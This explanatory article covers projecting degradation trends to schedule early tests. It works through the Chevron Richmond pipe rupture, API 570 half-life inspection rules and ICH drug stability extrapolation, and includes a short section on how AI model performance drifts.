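# Projecting gradual degradation forward to decide when to test early, in engineered systems and AI models

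## How a measured trend becomes an early warning

Trend projection is a technique in maintenance and quality control for estimating when a deteriorating system will stop being acceptable. Its users measure how fast the system is deteriorating and extend that rate into the future, usually to find out whether the next planned inspection will come soon enough. Power stations, refineries and drug manufacturers use some version of it, and people who run or evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) models have begun to try it.

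The limit is the value of a measured quantity beyond which the system is no longer acceptable, such as the minimum safe thickness of a pipe wall. The margin is the distance between the latest reading and the limit. A scheduled check is an inspection, test or evaluation at a date or interval set in advance. An extra test is one run before the next scheduled check because of something that monitoring showed.

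### Margin, rate and crossing time

Suppose a machine's performance score was 98 four months ago and is 92 today, and the operator may not run the machine below 80. The margin is 12 points. The score fell 6 points in four months, so the rate of change is 1.5 points a month. If the fall continues at that rate, the time left until the score reaches the limit, known as the crossing time, is

crossing time = margin / rate = 12 / 1.5 = 8 months.

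The next scheduled check is 12 months away, so if the trend continues, the machine will run below its limit for four months before anyone inspects it. For a quantity that rises towards its limit, such as vibration or crack length, the margin is the limit minus the reading, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

Eight months is only a best estimate. If each reading could be wrong by a point in either direction, the true fall over the four months was between 4 and 8 points. The rate is then between 1 and 2 points a month, and the score reaches 80 between 6 and 12 months from now. (Allowing for the error in today's 92 as well widens the range to between 5.5 and 13 months.) The range extends further on the late side because the time left is the remaining 12 points divided by the rate, and noisier readings make it more lopsided. If each reading could be wrong by 3 points, the rate could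 be zero, in which case the score never reaches 80, or 3 points a month, in which case it gets there in 4 months. The early end of the range, which is the one that matters for planning, is then only two months sooner than it was with the smaller error.

Working programmes usually have more than two readings and take their range from confidence bounds around a fitted line. Whatever the statistical method, the measurement still has to be finer than the change it is meant to catch. For oil samples from machinery, *Standard Guide for Practical Lubricant Condition Data Trend Analysis* (2020), from the international standards body ASTM, sets a minimum condition that the gap between the upper and lower control limits should be wider than the scatter of the test method. Similarly, when an AI model is scored on a set of questions, the number of questions determines the smallest change in its pass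 rate that is distinguishable from chance.

The decision rule follows from the early end of the range:

test early if the earliest plausible crossing comes before the next scheduled check plus the time needed to act.

In the example, the earliest plausible crossing is at 6 months and the check is at 12, so the operator should test early. If a repair takes two months to arrange, the extra test should happen within the next four months. Otherwise, the fastest plausible decline would leave too little time for the repair.

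The time allowed for action can be enough to justify an early test. If the machine declines more slowly from the same 92, with a best estimate of 0.8 points a month and a highest plausible rate of 0.9, it would reach its limit in 15 months at the estimated rate and 13.3 at the faster one. Both dates fall after the scheduled check at month 12. But if the machine is close to its limit at that check, only 1.3 months may remain for a two-month repair, so the rule calls for an extra test here as well.

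The US Department of Energy (DOE) recommends that engineers at its contractor-run nuclear facilities review trend graphs of equipment data at set intervals. Its standard on configuration management, the work of keeping a plant's equipment, design requirements and documents consistent with one another, gives this example: "if the trend graph indicates the equipment likely will not meet the acceptance criteria" by the time of the next planned test, "an adjustment in the test schedule and other maintenance actions would be necessary" (DOE, 2016). DOE's *Periodic Equipment Performance Monitoring* (1993) contains the same sentence almost word for word.

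DOE calls the approach proven and effective but gives no figures with the claim. Its wording is also a little looser than the rule above, because "likely" refers to the best estimate rather than the earliest plausible crossing, and the sentence does not explicitly allow for repair time. In the slower example, a contractor who followed DOE's wording literally would not change the schedule.

Many programmes also, or instead, use a cruder method. They set an alert level short of the limit, and a reading that reaches that level triggers closer monitoring or an extra test. One way to choose the level is to run the crossing-time formula backwards. If readings come monthly, a repair takes two months and the fastest plausible fall is 2 points a month, the alert level should be 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 points above the limit of 80, at 86. A reading just above 86 triggers no alert, but even if the score then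 falls at the fastest plausible rate, the next reading will trigger one with two months left for the repair. A fixed level ignores the current rate of decline, so it flags a machine that has scored a stable 85 for five years but misses one that has just dropped from 98 to 92.

An alert is usually a reason to check further before repairing anything, partly because the trend may be wrong. DOE's *Data Review, Trending, and Analysis* (1993) gives a maintenance coordinator several possible responses when readings approach the action criteria, including validating the trend, requesting more tests to confirm the suspected fault, and scheduling the repair.

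A trend can serve as a warning only if someone analyzes the data. The presidential commission on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger traced the accident to the failure of O-rings, the seals in the joints of a booster rocket. In a trend-analysis standard first published in 1988, NASA acknowledged that O-ring data from earlier flights showed a hazardous trend from January 1984 onwards, two years before the accident, and that nobody had run a quantitative trend analysis before the launch. NASA wrote this knowing which part had failed, which makes a trend much easier to pick out.

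### The P-F interval

Projection only works if there is a period when the deterioration is visible and the system still does its job. This period is called the P-F interval in reliability-centred maintenance, a planning method that airlines developed in the 1960s and 1970s and armed forces later adopted. P stands for potential failure and F for functional failure. The 2005 edition of the maintenance manual from NAVAIR, the US Navy's command for aircraft systems, defines a potential failure as a condition that an inspector can detect and that indicates a functional failure is coming. It also defines a functional failure as the point at which the item can no longer perform within the limits its user has specified. For metal fatigue, P might be the first crack an inspector can see and F the crack length at which the part is no longer fit to fly.

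Checks have to be closer together than this interval. Suppose a crack takes six months to grow from visible to dangerous and inspectors look once a year. A crack that becomes visible one month after an inspection will reach the dangerous length five months before the next one, and every inspection on record will have been clean. NAVAIR sets the inspection interval as

I = PF / n,

where n is the number of inspections that fit inside the P-F interval. Individual items differ, and NAVAIR gives the example of three whose intervals are 650, 700 and 920 hours. Where a failure would endanger people, planners should use the shortest. Two inspections within 650 hours means one every 325.

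*JAP(D) 100C-22*, the British military's guide to the same method, requires checks for safety-related failures to be spaced at less than half the shortest likely P-F interval. For failures that affect only cost or availability, any spacing shorter than the full interval is acceptable. With the tighter spacing, the first check after a fault becomes detectable leaves at least half the interval for a repair, provided that check finds the fault.

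Inspectors miss things, and n can allow for that. If one check detects an existing fault with probability θ, it misses with probability 1 − θ, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting that equal to the highest acceptable probability of failure, P_acc, gives

n = ln(P_acc) / ln(1 − θ).

Gary West, a maintenance engineer, works through an example in Reliabilityweb's *RCM On Condition Task Interval Determination*. Twelve bolts hold a structure together, and it may collapse if any four come undone. The reviewers judge that collapse would come two years after the first bolt starts to loosen (the P-F interval), that an inspection has a 90% chance of catching a loosening bolt, and that the acceptable probability of collapse is 1 in 100,000. The formula gives five inspections in those two years, or one every 0.4 years (about five months). Halving the P-F interval would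 have given twelve months. Raising the detection rate to 95% lengthens the inspection interval only to about half a year.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the inspections are independent. If an inspector overlooks a bolt because it is hard to see, the same inspector will probably overlook it next time, so five inspections may be little better than one.

NAVAIR points out that none of this requires failures to arrive at a predictable age, because a fault can start at random and still take a fairly consistent time to develop. This matters because most complex equipment has no predictable age of failure. Of the six failure patterns that airline research identified, *JAP(D) 100C-22* lists only two with a distinct wear-out age, and together they account for less than 8%.

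Planners estimate a P-F interval for a type of item from tests, service records or judgement, and use it to set the regular timetable. A crossing time is calculated from the readings on one item, and can show that this item is deteriorating too fast for the timetable.

### Steady, accelerating and sudden change

The crossing-time formula assumes that the rate will stay the same. That assumption is often good enough between two checks when the loss is slow, as in NASA's example of a performance trend, the declining electrical output of a solar panel in space.

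When a decline accelerates, the formula gives a date that is too late. In the earlier example, the score starts at 92 and falls by 1.5 points a month. If that monthly rate grows by 0.25 points every month, the total fall after t months is 1.5t + 0.125t², which reaches 12 points at about 5.5 months instead of 8. This is earlier than the 6 months at the early end of the original range, which allowed for uncertainty about the rate but assumed a straight-line decline.

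Updating the projection with new readings corrects much of the error. Three months into the accelerating decline, the score is about 86.4, and it fell 2.1 points in the latest month. A new straight-line projection gives another 3 months before the score reaches the limit, or 6 in total, while the true total is 5.5. Projections therefore need regular revision, and a lasting change in the rate, called a trend break, deserves attention even when the limit is still far off. ASTM treats a significant change in trend as a sign of a developing failure in its own right.

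Some deterioration accelerates after a long period in which instruments detect nothing. In *Advanced Instrumentation, Information, and Control System Technologies*, Meyer, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2011) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory examine this problem in nuclear plants that may run for 60 to 80 years. They explain that many kinds of damage begin with a microscopic incubation phase that the usual inspection techniques do not detect. Stress corrosion cracking, in which a metal cracks under the combined effect of load and a corrosive environment, has a long incubation phase and then a short phase of crack growth. Plant operators can therefore collect many years of flat readings, project them forward to a distant crossing time, and have a crack appear and grow between two inspections. Extrapolating the flat readings more carefully would not help. The researchers propose monitoring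 continuously and finding measurements that respond to the earlier damage.

A step change is sudden and has no preceding trend. If a reading falls from 92 on Monday to 75 on Tuesday, no projection made on Monday could have given warning. Frequent measurement can help people notice the change sooner. When the cause is a known event, such as a repair or a software update, testing right after the event works better than following any schedule.

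A projection covers only the kinds of failure that someone thought to measure, so something else can fail while the measured quantity is fine. DOE's *Degradation Trending* (1993) describes a case from commercial nuclear plants, where liquid in certain pipes settled into layers of different temperature and put stresses on the pipe wall that the designers had not anticipated. DOE advised considering additional measurements aimed at unexpected degradation, because such degradation often ends a component's life early.

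### Four ways an AI system can change

A trained AI model consists largely of weights, the numerical values that training produced. Unlike metal, which corrodes, and bearings, which wear, a stored copy of the weights stays the same over time. AI systems still show drift, meaning change over time in measured behaviour or performance, whatever the cause or speed. Drift can arise in four ways, which differ in how much a trend line can help.

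A model's predictions can become less accurate even if its weights stay the same, because the conditions it is used in change. For example, a hospital may use a model that estimates patients' risk from past records, and over the years the patients, treatments and record-keeping habits all change. This is the closest parallel to wear, because populations often shift gradually, and a projection can catch gradual decline. But the change can also be sudden, as when a new records system alters the model's inputs overnight.

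A served model is one that users reach through a provider's name or interface. The provider can change the instructions, the surrounding software or the underlying model while the name stays the same. These changes happen in steps, on dates the provider chooses. An outside user who measures once a month may see several small steps as a gradual trend, but that trend will predict nothing about the next update.

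Retraining the weights, on newer data or for a different purpose, produces a different model, so it is natural to measure a trend by retraining rather than by month. If each retraining moves behaviour a little in the same direction, it may be reasonable to project the trend over the next few. That projection is no longer justified if the training data or method changes.

Finally, a new model can replace the old one. A graph of successive releases may look much like a graph of a thinning pipe, with time along the bottom and a limit drawn across it, but the quantity is often a capability rising towards a level at which the developer has promised more precautions. The points belong to different systems, so the slope depends on what developers build and when they release it, and no physical process keeps the next point on the trend.

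## Refinery pipes: inspecting at half the remaining life

Oil refineries use one of the simplest rules for turning a trend into an inspection date. It comes from API 570, the piping inspection code of the American Petroleum Institute (API), a US trade association that also writes technical standards. Inspectors measure the thickness of a pipe's wall at chosen points, estimate how fast the metal is corroding, and calculate

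remaining life = (actual thickness − minimum required thickness) / corrosion rate.

This applies the crossing-time formula to wall thickness. The next measurement is due after half the remaining life or a fixed maximum interval, whichever is shorter.

The maximum interval depends on how much harm a leak could do. Reliamag's *API 510, 570, and 653 Inspection Intervals*, a trade guide that covers the current fifth edition of the code (2024, with a 2025 addendum), gives five years for Class 1 pipes and ten years for Classes 2 and 3. Class 1, the most dangerous, includes pipes whose contents would vaporize quickly in a leak and could form an explosive cloud. Most pipes inside a processing unit belong to Class 2. Class 3 includes pipes with flammable contents that barely vaporize when they leak, in places where few people work. For Class 4, the least dangerous, measurement is optional. Owners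 can instead use intervals from a documented risk assessment, which are often longer.

Suppose a pipe wall has thinned from 7.0 to 6.1 mm in six years, or 0.15 mm a year, and the minimum thickness is 4.0 mm. The remaining life is (6.1 − 4.0) / 0.15 = 14 years, so inspectors must measure again within 7 years, or within 5 if the pipe is in Class 1.

### What halving protects against

If the wall in this example is thinning at 0.30 mm a year, twice the measured rate, it will reach its 4.0 mm limit in 7 years, just when the inspection is due. If the true rate is more than double the measured rate, the pipe will pass its limit before the inspection. In general, if the true rate is k times the measured rate, the fraction of the margin left at the inspection is 1 − k/2. That is half the margin if the measurement was right and a quarter if the true rate is 1.5 times the measured rate.

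The rule therefore uses a fixed allowance for error instead of estimating the earliest plausible crossing. This is convenient for a refinery with thousands of measuring points because nobody has to work out confidence bounds, but good and bad measurements get the same allowance. If each reading in the example could be wrong by 0.2 mm, the true loss over six years was at most 1.3 mm, or about 0.22 mm a year, which is well within the factor of two. Had the inspectors taken the two readings only a year apart and found a loss of 0.15 mm, the true loss could have been 0.55 mm, nearly four times as much and more than halving would cover. Halving also leaves no time for a repair if the true rate is twice the estimate, since the pipe is then at its limit on the day of the inspection.

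Repeated halving would shrink the intervals towards zero. If the wall keeps thinning at 0.15 mm a year, the pipe has 7 years left at the first inspection and 3.5 at the second. To avoid ever-shorter intervals, the code allows an exception once less than four years remain, when the interval can be the whole remaining life, up to two years. The pipe could then run for two more years, be inspected, and run for the final year and a half with no allowance for error in that last interval. By that stage, planning a replacement makes more sense than planning another measurement.

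### Long-term and short-term rates

Inspectors calculate the corrosion rate in two ways. The long-term rate is the total loss since the first measurement divided by the years since then. The short-term rate uses only the last two measurements.

Suppose the pipe in the example also had a reading of 6.6 mm in year 4. It lost 0.4 mm in the first four years and 0.5 mm in the next two. The long-term rate is still 0.15 mm a year, which gives 14 years of remaining life. But the short-term rate is 0.25 mm a year, which gives 8.4 years of remaining life and an inspection within 4.2 years. The long-term rate can hide a recent acceleration because it averages it with years of slower corrosion. The short-term rate shows the acceleration sooner, but measurement error distorts it more because the loss between the two readings is smaller.

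Under an earlier edition of the code, inspectors were supposed to use the higher rate in most cases. According to Reliamag, under the current edition they compare the two rates to see which gives the shorter remaining life, then work with a corrosion specialist to pick the one that best reflects how the plant now runs. This makes sense if, say, the refinery has gone back to a less corrosive crude oil and the higher rate is out of date. But it also makes it easier for an inspector who would rather not shut down a unit to choose the lower rate.

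### The Richmond refinery fire

On August 6, 2012, a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) gives the fullest account in *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015). The pipe was eight inches across and carried light gas oil at about 340°C away from the column that separates crude oil into its components. Its wall was originally 8.2 mm thick.

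The cause was sulfidation corrosion, in which sulfur compounds in hot oil react with the iron in steel and gradually thin the wall. Silicon in the steel slows the reaction. Carbon steel with less than 0.10% silicon by weight can corrode up to 16 times as fast as carbon steel with more. The pipe dated from 1976, and until the mid-1980s manufacturers followed several specifications, some of which set no minimum for silicon, so a single line could contain pieces, welded end to end, that corroded at very different rates in the same oil. The piece that burst was 1.3 metres long and contained 0.01% silicon. The elbow next to it contained 0.16% and had lost much less metal.

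Chevron had 19 measuring points on the eight-inch line, including one on that elbow, but none on the piece that burst. Inspectors usually put their points on elbows and other fittings, because turbulent flow tends to wear the metal fastest there. But the way fittings are made generally gives them a relatively high percentage of silicon, which slows sulfidation, so inspectors were measuring some of the places where it thinned the metal least. In 2011 Chevron added 12 points on straight pieces, but again none on the one that burst. After the fire, Chevron (2013) acknowledged that low-silicon pipe can corrode at an accelerated rate that existing measuring points do not readily detect.

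The 2009 edition of API 570 gave high-temperature sulfur corrosion (sulfidation) as an example of a fairly uniform process that needs fewer measuring points. This conflicted with RP 939-C, the sulfidation guidance API had published six months earlier. RP 939-C warned that low-silicon pieces could corrode 2 to 10 times faster than their neighbours, and that inspectors would struggle to find such a piece unless they were "fortunate enough" to have a measuring point on it.

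Chevron's inspectors projected from the points they did measure that the line would last until a planned shutdown in 2016. When an operator found oil dripping from the line on the afternoon of August 6, the inspectors relied on this projection and told the people gathered there that the wall was thick enough. The group suspected local damage, perhaps from a pipe support rubbing against the line, and firefighters began stripping off the insulation to find it while the unit kept running. The leak worsened, and a cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 employees and caught fire about two minutes later. Eighteen had got out by then, and the last, a firefighter inside a fire engine, escaped through the flames in protective clothing. Six employees had minor injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment for breathing problems, chest pain and other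 complaints, and hospitals admitted about 20.

### Ten years of warnings

Chevron staff had made six recommendations over ten years to inspect the line more thoroughly or replace it, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Board Tells Chevron to Check Refineries for Damage* (2013). In 2002 an employee found that the line was running hotter than before, which would speed up the corrosion, and called for more inspection and possibly a more resistant steel. In response, an inspector had the contractors who were measuring the elbow also measure the straight pipe about a foot to either side. One of those straight pieces had lost roughly a third of its wall thickness, and it burst ten years later.

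Under Chevron's guidelines, extra measurements like this one went into a notes file, so the reading never entered the data that planners used to judge remaining life. Nobody measured the piece again. The inspector recommended upgrading the line at the next shutdown, in 2007, but the planning team refused because the readings in the database showed enough thickness.

Later warnings met similar obstacles. In 2006 a team of engineers and other specialists recommended monitoring the whole line with experimental sensors that fit around a pipe. The refinery installed them on only a small part of it, and when the data proved unreliable, nobody checked every piece by hand. In 2009 Chevron's corrosion specialists advised its refineries to measure every component of hot carbon-steel lines. Staff at Richmond thought their budget didn't allow for that much work and asked to replace the line at the 2011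 shutdown. The planners refused, again because the existing readings did not support it. The CSB noted that the planners demanded hard data even for requests meant to collect it.

Chevron left the eight-inch section in place despite evidence from similar pipes. CSB investigators found that in 2001 the company had fitted stainless steel in the same section of a nearly identical unit at its El Segundo refinery. During the 2011 shutdown at Richmond, a twelve-inch section of the same line turned out to be so thin that workers had to replace much of it. The eight-inch section was the same age, was made to the same steel specification and carried the same oil, but the planners replaced only the parts for which they had bad readings.

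### What the rule could have caught

The half-life rule, applied to the 19 measuring points, could not have caught the thin piece. Inspecting at half the remaining life allows for a true corrosion rate up to twice the measured one, but low-silicon pieces can corrode faster than ordinary ones by a factor several times larger than that. A more careful projection from the same points would have better estimated when the measured pieces would wear out, but not when the thin one would.

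The 2002 reading was from the right piece, so we can estimate when the rule would have required the next one. The piece had lost a third of its wall thickness in 26 years, which left about 5.5 mm and gives a long-term rate of about 0.1 mm a year. API's default minimum for an eight-inch pipe is 2.8 mm, although that figure is for cooler pipes and a hot one probably needs more. On these numbers, the piece had about 26 years left in 2002, and measuring again after half that time would have meant 2015, three years after the fire.

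So the fixed maximum interval would have had to trigger the inspection. Claims Journal reported that the wall near the rupture was on average about 40% thinner than a dime, or about 0.8 mm. If the piece went from 5.5 mm to 0.8 mm in ten years, it was losing nearly 0.5 mm a year, more than four times its earlier average. The comparison is rough, because the two figures may come from different spots and "a third" was an approximation. But the line was also running hotter and the refinery was processing crude oil with more sulfur, which fits faster thinning.

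At that pace, the piece would have thinned to less than 2.8 mm in about 2008. A ten-year maximum interval between inspections would have been too long, but a five-year maximum would have required an inspection in 2007, when the wall was about 3.1 mm thick. The long-term rate would then have given about two years of remaining life, and the short-term rate less than one. Either estimate would have justified replacing the pipe during that year's shutdown.

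A separate mistake in 2011 involved the alert level, which Chevron had set at 3.6 mm for this line. Even without a reading from the thin piece, the wall was projected to fall below that level before 2016, based on readings from the slower-corroding pieces. This was enough to raise an alarm and should have prompted a careful calculation of the true limit. A design engineer had already calculated a structural minimum of 0.9 mm for a short stretch of pipe near a pump, and the inspector mistakenly thought it applied to the whole eight-inch line upstream of the pump. The refinery then lowered the alert level to 2.5 mm, which the same trend would not reach before the shutdown. The CSB concluded that using API's default of 2.8 mm as the limit would have given a remaining life of less than ten years and should have started a discussion about replacing the line.

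### Measuring every piece once

After the fire, Chevron measured all the piping in the crude unit that was susceptible to sulfidation. Of 4,600 components, four were corroding faster than the pipe next to them. Taking more samples is not much help in finding so few. A random check of 460 components, a tenth of the total, would miss all four about two times in three.

Statistical methods can allow for places that nobody has measured. *Condition Monitoring Optimization Part 2* (Waters and Myers, 2021) recommends Bayesian analysis, which combines the readings with what experts already know about the equipment. At Richmond, the useful prior knowledge was that old carbon-steel lines can contain low-silicon pieces. Without it, a model would probably have treated the unmeasured pieces as similar to the measured ones. Waters and Myers, who both work for the inspection company Pinnacle, also allow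 for inspections that cover the right place but miss the damage, as happened with a flaw at the Indian Point nuclear plant.

The CSB asked API to make refineries either inspect every component of a susceptible line once or replace the line with a more resistant steel. API moved towards this slowly. The 2016 edition of the piping code acknowledged that low-silicon pieces corrode faster, but said only that "consideration should be given" to inspecting each segment, according to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* on the code. In 2019 API revised its sulfidation guidance to say that low-silicon pieces should become permanent measuring points (CSB, *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, 2021). An October 2025 addendum to API 570, issued thirteen years after the fire, recommends but does not require at least one inspection of every piping component (Messer, acting general counsel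 of the CSB, *Board Action Report*, 2026).

Chevron also made it harder to lower the alert level. Its procedures require a documented technical review, then approval from two levels of management, according to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017).

The original thickness of each piece is usually known, so one later measurement is enough to calculate its long-term thinning rate, provided the pipe has been in service long enough for the differences to show. Inspectors can then put permanent measuring points on the pieces that are thinning fastest. Replacing the line with steel that contains 9% chromium deals with the problem more directly. At Richmond's temperatures, carbon steel corrodes about nine times as fast as this steel and varies much more from piece to piece. The CSB judged that the usual practice of measuring at a few points would be sufficient for the chromium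 steel.

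## Medicines in storage: how far a stability trend may be extended

Drug manufacturers calculate the allowance for error from their measurements, whereas refinery inspectors halve the remaining life regardless of how good their measurements are. Noisy or sparse readings therefore give a medicine a shorter shelf life than precise ones.

A company usually has to put an expiry date on a medicine before it has kept any of it for that long. It bases the date on stability testing, in which it stores samples at a controlled temperature and humidity, removes some at set months, and measures whatever might change, such as the amount of active ingredient or the level of breakdown products. FORUM Institut's *Stability Testing of Drug Products*, a training provider's white paper, gives the usual timetable as every 3 months in the first year and every 6 or 12 months after that. The company also keeps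 a second set of samples at 40°C and 75% relative humidity, known as the accelerated condition, because heat and moisture speed up most of the reactions that spoil a drug.

The method for turning these results into a shelf life comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. For two decades the relevant guideline was ICH Q1E. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it in 2004, noting that such guidance is not binding. US regulations do, however, require companies to justify their expiry dates with valid stability data, according to *Which GMP Requirements Apply to Stability Studies in the Pharmaceutical Industry?*.

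ICH has merged Q1E and the related guidelines into a single document, Q1. It released a draft in April 2025, available as FDA's *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), and published the final version on November 26, 2026. Regulators can now put it into effect, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026). ICH made several changes to the draft, so figures from it may differ in the final text.

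### Where the confidence bound meets the limit

Suppose a company tests a tablet at 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 18 months. The content of active ingredient starts at 100% of the labelled amount and falls in a straight line by 0.15 percentage points a month. The line reaches the 95% limit after 5 / 0.15, or about 33 months.

The company cannot claim 33 months, because the true line may be steeper than the fitted one. Under both Q1E and the draft of Q1, the shelf life ends where the 95% confidence bound of the line meets the limit. For a quantity that falls towards a lower limit, the bound at month x is

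bound = a − bx − q × s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / S).

Here a is the starting value, b the monthly fall and n the number of readings. The average test month is x̄, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the test months from that average. The residual standard deviation, s, measures how far readings typically lie from the line. The multiplier q comes from Student's t distribution and is larger when there are few readings, because s is then less certain.

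In the example, n is 6, x̄ is 8 and S is 210. With s at 0.3 and q at 2.13, the bound is

100 − 0.15x − 2.13 × 0.3 × √(1/6 + (x − 8)² / 210),

which reaches 95 at about 27 months, six months before the line does.

The gap between the line and the bound is 0.26 points at month 8, 0.5 at month 18 and 0.9 at month 27. It widens because the line's slope is uncertain, and an error in the slope has a larger effect further from the middle of the data. The slope could plausibly be steeper by 0.044 points a month, which adds up to 0.84 points over the 19 months from month 8 to month 27. The line's height in the middle of the data is also uncertain. That uncertainty contributes the 1/n and matters equally at every date.

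This method attaches a probability to the earliest plausible crossing. If the decline is a straight line and the errors follow a normal distribution, it gives too long a shelf life in only 5% of studies. If those assumptions about the errors fail, analysts can refit the trend to many resampled copies of the data, a method called the bootstrap. The AI evaluation group METR uses the bootstrap for the upper bound of its six-month projection of AI capability.

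The bound applies to the average content of the batch. Single readings scatter around that average, so a test at month 27 could come out below 95 even if the batch average is not. Allowing for the scatter of one new reading would make the date about a month earlier.

More scatter shortens the shelf life. If s were 0.6, the bound would reach the limit at about 23 months. The table shows how the shelf life increases with longer testing, for the same line and scatter (s = 0.3). The last column gives the longest shelf life the draft guideline allows, under its most generous conditions, for a product stored at room temperature.

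| Tested up to | Readings | Bound meets the limit | Maximum shelf life under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 3 | 10 months | 12 months |
| Month 12 | 5 | 24 months | 24 months |
| Month 18 | 6 | 27 months | 30 months |
| Month 24 | 7 | 29 months | 36 months |

Three readings justify very little even when they lie close to a line, because almost any three readings lie fairly close to some line.

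Companies must repeat the calculation for each property that may change, and the shelf life cannot be longer than the shortest result. They also need data from at least three batches. If one batch loses 0.18 points a month instead of 0.15, its bound meets the limit at about 24 months, and the company can claim no more than that for the product.

However, the company can pool the batches if a statistical test finds no real difference between them. Pooling three batches that all behaved like the one in the example would give 30 months instead of 27, because the bound narrows as readings accumulate. Companies therefore have a reason to want the batches to look alike, and a test can easily miss a real difference when there are few readings per batch. The draft suggests a significance level of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.05. The higher level makes it easier to conclude that the batches differ,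 and wrongly keeping them separate is safer than wrongly pooling them.

### Caps on extrapolation

The confidence bound covers errors in the slope of a straight line but not the possibility that the trend is curved. Within the tested period, a statistician can see whether the readings curve away from the line. Beyond that period, "no such internal check is possible", according to FDA's draft text. ICH therefore caps how far a company can extrapolate, regardless of the confidence bound.

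The cap depends mainly on the accelerated samples. If they show a "significant change" within six months, such as a 5% change in the content of active ingredient or a failed specification, the company also looks at samples from an intermediate condition, milder than the accelerated one. These are the draft's caps for synthetic drugs:

| Results | Room temperature | Refrigerated |
|---|---|---|
| No significant change at the accelerated condition, and either a statistical analysis or almost no change to analyse | Twice the tested period, at most 12 months beyond it | 1.5 times, at most 6 months beyond |
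| No significant change at the accelerated condition, some change or scatter in the data, no statistical analysis | 1.5 times, at most 6 months beyond | At most 3 months beyond |
| Significant change at the accelerated condition but not at the intermediate one, with statistical analysis | 1.5 times, at most 6 months beyond | None |
| The same, without statistical analysis | At most 3 months beyond | None |
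| Significant change at both conditions | None | None |

In the example, with 18 months of data, the highest possible cap is 30 months, so the 27-month bound sets the shelf life. If the tablets had deteriorated at 40°C but not at the intermediate condition, the cap would be 24 months and would set the shelf life instead.

The cap matters most for products that barely change. If the tablet lost only 0.05 points a month, the bound would not reach the limit until nearly 57 months, more than three times the tested period, but the cap would still be 30 months. As with cracks that take years to start, 18 months of flat readings are weak evidence about month 50. A company with such a product may still find the cap wasteful, and the draft allows longer extrapolation with more elaborate models.

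Chemistry gives some grounds for projecting a straight line for synthetic drugs. FDA's draft allows companies to assume that a synthetic drug's active ingredient, breakdown products and preservatives generally change at a constant rate during long-term storage. This assumption does not extend to biological products such as therapeutic proteins, and the caps in the table do not apply to them. For those products, the draft discusses extrapolation mainly for well-understood substances that are kept frozen and show no meaningful change. The projection could then cover up to 1.5 times the tested period, but no more than 12 months beyond it.

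Some drugs degrade quickly at first and then level off. A straight line fitted to the early readings underestimates their shelf life, which is a safe error. But as the company adds readings from the flat part, the line becomes less steep and the calculated expiry date moves later, sometimes past the true one.

A bend in the other direction, toward faster loss, is more dangerous. Many medicines contain additives that slow their decay, and these can run out. Suppose the tablet contains an antioxidant that lasts 20 months, after which the loss triples to 0.45 points a month. The content is 97.0 at month 20 and reaches 95 at month 24.4. Six perfect readings up to month 18 would not have shown this change coming, and the confidence bound of 27 months and the cap of 30 would both have been too late. The accelerated samples might have shown it, if heat used up the antioxidant within six months.

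The remaining protection is to keep testing. Under the draft, a company that extrapolates must continue its original studies until they cover the whole shelf life. The company made those samples before approval, so they are older than the medicine on sale, and if they fail at month 24, there is still time to shorten the dates on newer batches. The company must also add at least one production batch of each strength to the programme every year. These samples give much less warning because they are the same age as the tablets from that batch in people's cupboards. A company that makes 50 batches of one strength a year can also meet the minimum by testing just one, so a fault confined to another batch could go unmeasured, much as the thin piece of pipe at Richmond did.

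### Results that pass but depart from the trend

A reading of 95.2 at month 24 is above the limit of 95, so the batch passes, but the reading is 1.2 points below the value the trend line predicts. Quality departments call this an out-of-trend result, whereas a result beyond the limit is out-of-specification. Checking for out-of-trend results works like an alert level that moves with the expected decline, so it can catch a bad reading well before readings get close to the limit.

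Three tests are in common use. The by-time-point test compares a reading with those of earlier batches at the same age. The slope test compares the batch's rate of decline with the rates of earlier batches. The regression-band test fits a line to the batch's own earlier readings and checks whether the new one falls within a band around it. This band is wider than the confidence bound used for shelf life because it has to allow for the scatter of a single reading:

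half-width = k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S),

where k is 1.96 for a 95% band if the laboratory knows s well from long experience.

The tests detect different faults. Suppose many earlier batches started at 100 on average and lost 0.15 points a month. The standard deviation between batches was 0.4 for the starting value and 0.02 for the monthly loss, and readings scatter by 0.3 as before. Batch A starts high, at 100.6, but loses 0.22 points a month, so it will reach 95 at about month 25, before its 27-month expiry date. Batch B is the one whose antioxidant runs out at month 20. For simplicity, assume that every reading falls exactly on the batch's true curve and that every test uses 95% limits.

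| Test | Batch A: steady but too fast | Batch B: normal until month 20, then fast |
|---|---|---|
| By time point | Passes at every test up to month 24, when it reads 95.3 and the lower limit is 95.0 | Passes at month 24 with 95.2 |
| Slope | Fails at month 18, when the steepest acceptable loss is 0.206 points a month | Passes at month 24, with a fitted loss of 0.188 against a maximum of 0.198 |
| Regression band | Always passes, because it follows its own line | Fails at month 24, when the band ends at 95.5 |

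The by-time-point test misses both faults. It is the simplest of the three and does not assume a linear decline, but ordinary differences between batches make its limits wide, and Batch A's high starting value hides its fast decline. The slope test averages over the whole history, so it is good at detecting a batch that is abnormal from the start but slow to detect a late change. The regression band detects the late change but misses a batch that has always been abnormal, so a company worried about both faults needs at least two of the tests.

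The width of the band also depends on how well the laboratory knows the scatter. If it had to estimate s from Batch B's six readings alone, k would rise from 1.96 to 2.78, the band would extend down to 95.1, and the reading of 95.2 would pass.

### False alarms

With 95% limits, one normal result in 20 triggers a false alarm. If a laboratory measures five properties of a batch on eight dates, it makes 40 comparisons and can expect two false alarms per batch. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

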